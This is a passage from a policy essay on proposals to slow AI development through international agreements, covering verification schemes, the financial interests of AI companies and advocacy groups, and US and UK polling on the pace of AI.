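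Others would accept a more limited agreement, such as one on the shared warning signs that Wagman proposes. IFP recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI's abilities and prepare ways to verify them. Such a pact would require little before a warning appears, so it may be the kind that governments are most likely to sign.

The events of 2026 raise doubt about whether a list of warning signs would lead governments to act. Such a list would probably include an event like the attack on Hugging Face. That attack alarmed Amodei, but Washington responded with voluntary audits, and Beijing called talk of a slowdown fearmongering. A warning sign will probably have more effect if the parties have written down beforehand what each must stop doing when it appears.

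The Toda Peace Institute, which works on peace and disarmament, objects to starting with a coalition of democracies. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin a process on verification, and it wants an international body authorized to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This approach would answer the complaint that America is writing the rules to suit itself, but the United States and China would still have to let the body in.

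### What the speakers stand to gain

The companies that talk about slowing down also have a lot of money at stake. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A ban on more advanced AI would wipe out much of that value.

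A slower pace under shared rules would hurt these companies less and might even suit them. The leading companies would keep their lead, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. Export controls also hold back their Chinese competitors. Anthropic's argument that democracies must lead in AI may well be sincere, but it also favours an American AI company. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei said that the company would put substantial money behind its own legislative proposals. Nvidia would lose more than most from any cap on computing power because it sells the chips.

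These interests do not make the arguments wrong, but they affect how much weight to give an unsupported opinion. When Amodei says his own industry is moving too fast, he invites regulation that could cost Anthropic revenue, so the statement is fairly credible. His statement that a halt is infeasible favors his business, so it needs independent evidence. MIRI and ControlAI do not sell AI, but they depend on supporters who believe that superintelligence is an urgent danger, and they would find it awkward to conclude that a ban is hopeless.

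### What the public supports

Americans are more cautious about AI than their government. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the survey, 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast.

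In the same survey, about eight in ten people said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. The fear of losing a race to China, which dominates the debate in Washington, therefore seems to matter less to voters. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published two days before the AP-NORC interviews began, three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage.

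Campaign groups have asked the public more directly about a ban. In January 2025 YouGov questioned 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof of safety first, and the two groups may disagree a lot once a company claims to have that proof.

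None of these questions mentions what enforcement would involve. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centers, higher prices caused by trade sanctions, or an attack on another country's computers. "Too fast" is also a judgement about speed in the United States, so a person who holds it might want domestic measures such as safety tests, fewer data centers or more help for displaced workers. If mentioning foreign inspectors put off a quarter of the 64%, support would fall to 48%.

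Support for a ban may depend on whether people think it would work. In the early 1980s large majorities of Americans favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but support dropped sharply when pollsters asked them to suppose that the Soviet Union could cheat. Better verification could therefore increase public support as well as catch violators. For now, worried voters have no obvious way to turn their concern into policy. In the AP-NORC survey 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. A politician who proposed strict limits would have a sympathetic public, but would have to defend inspections and sanctions that few voters have yet considered.
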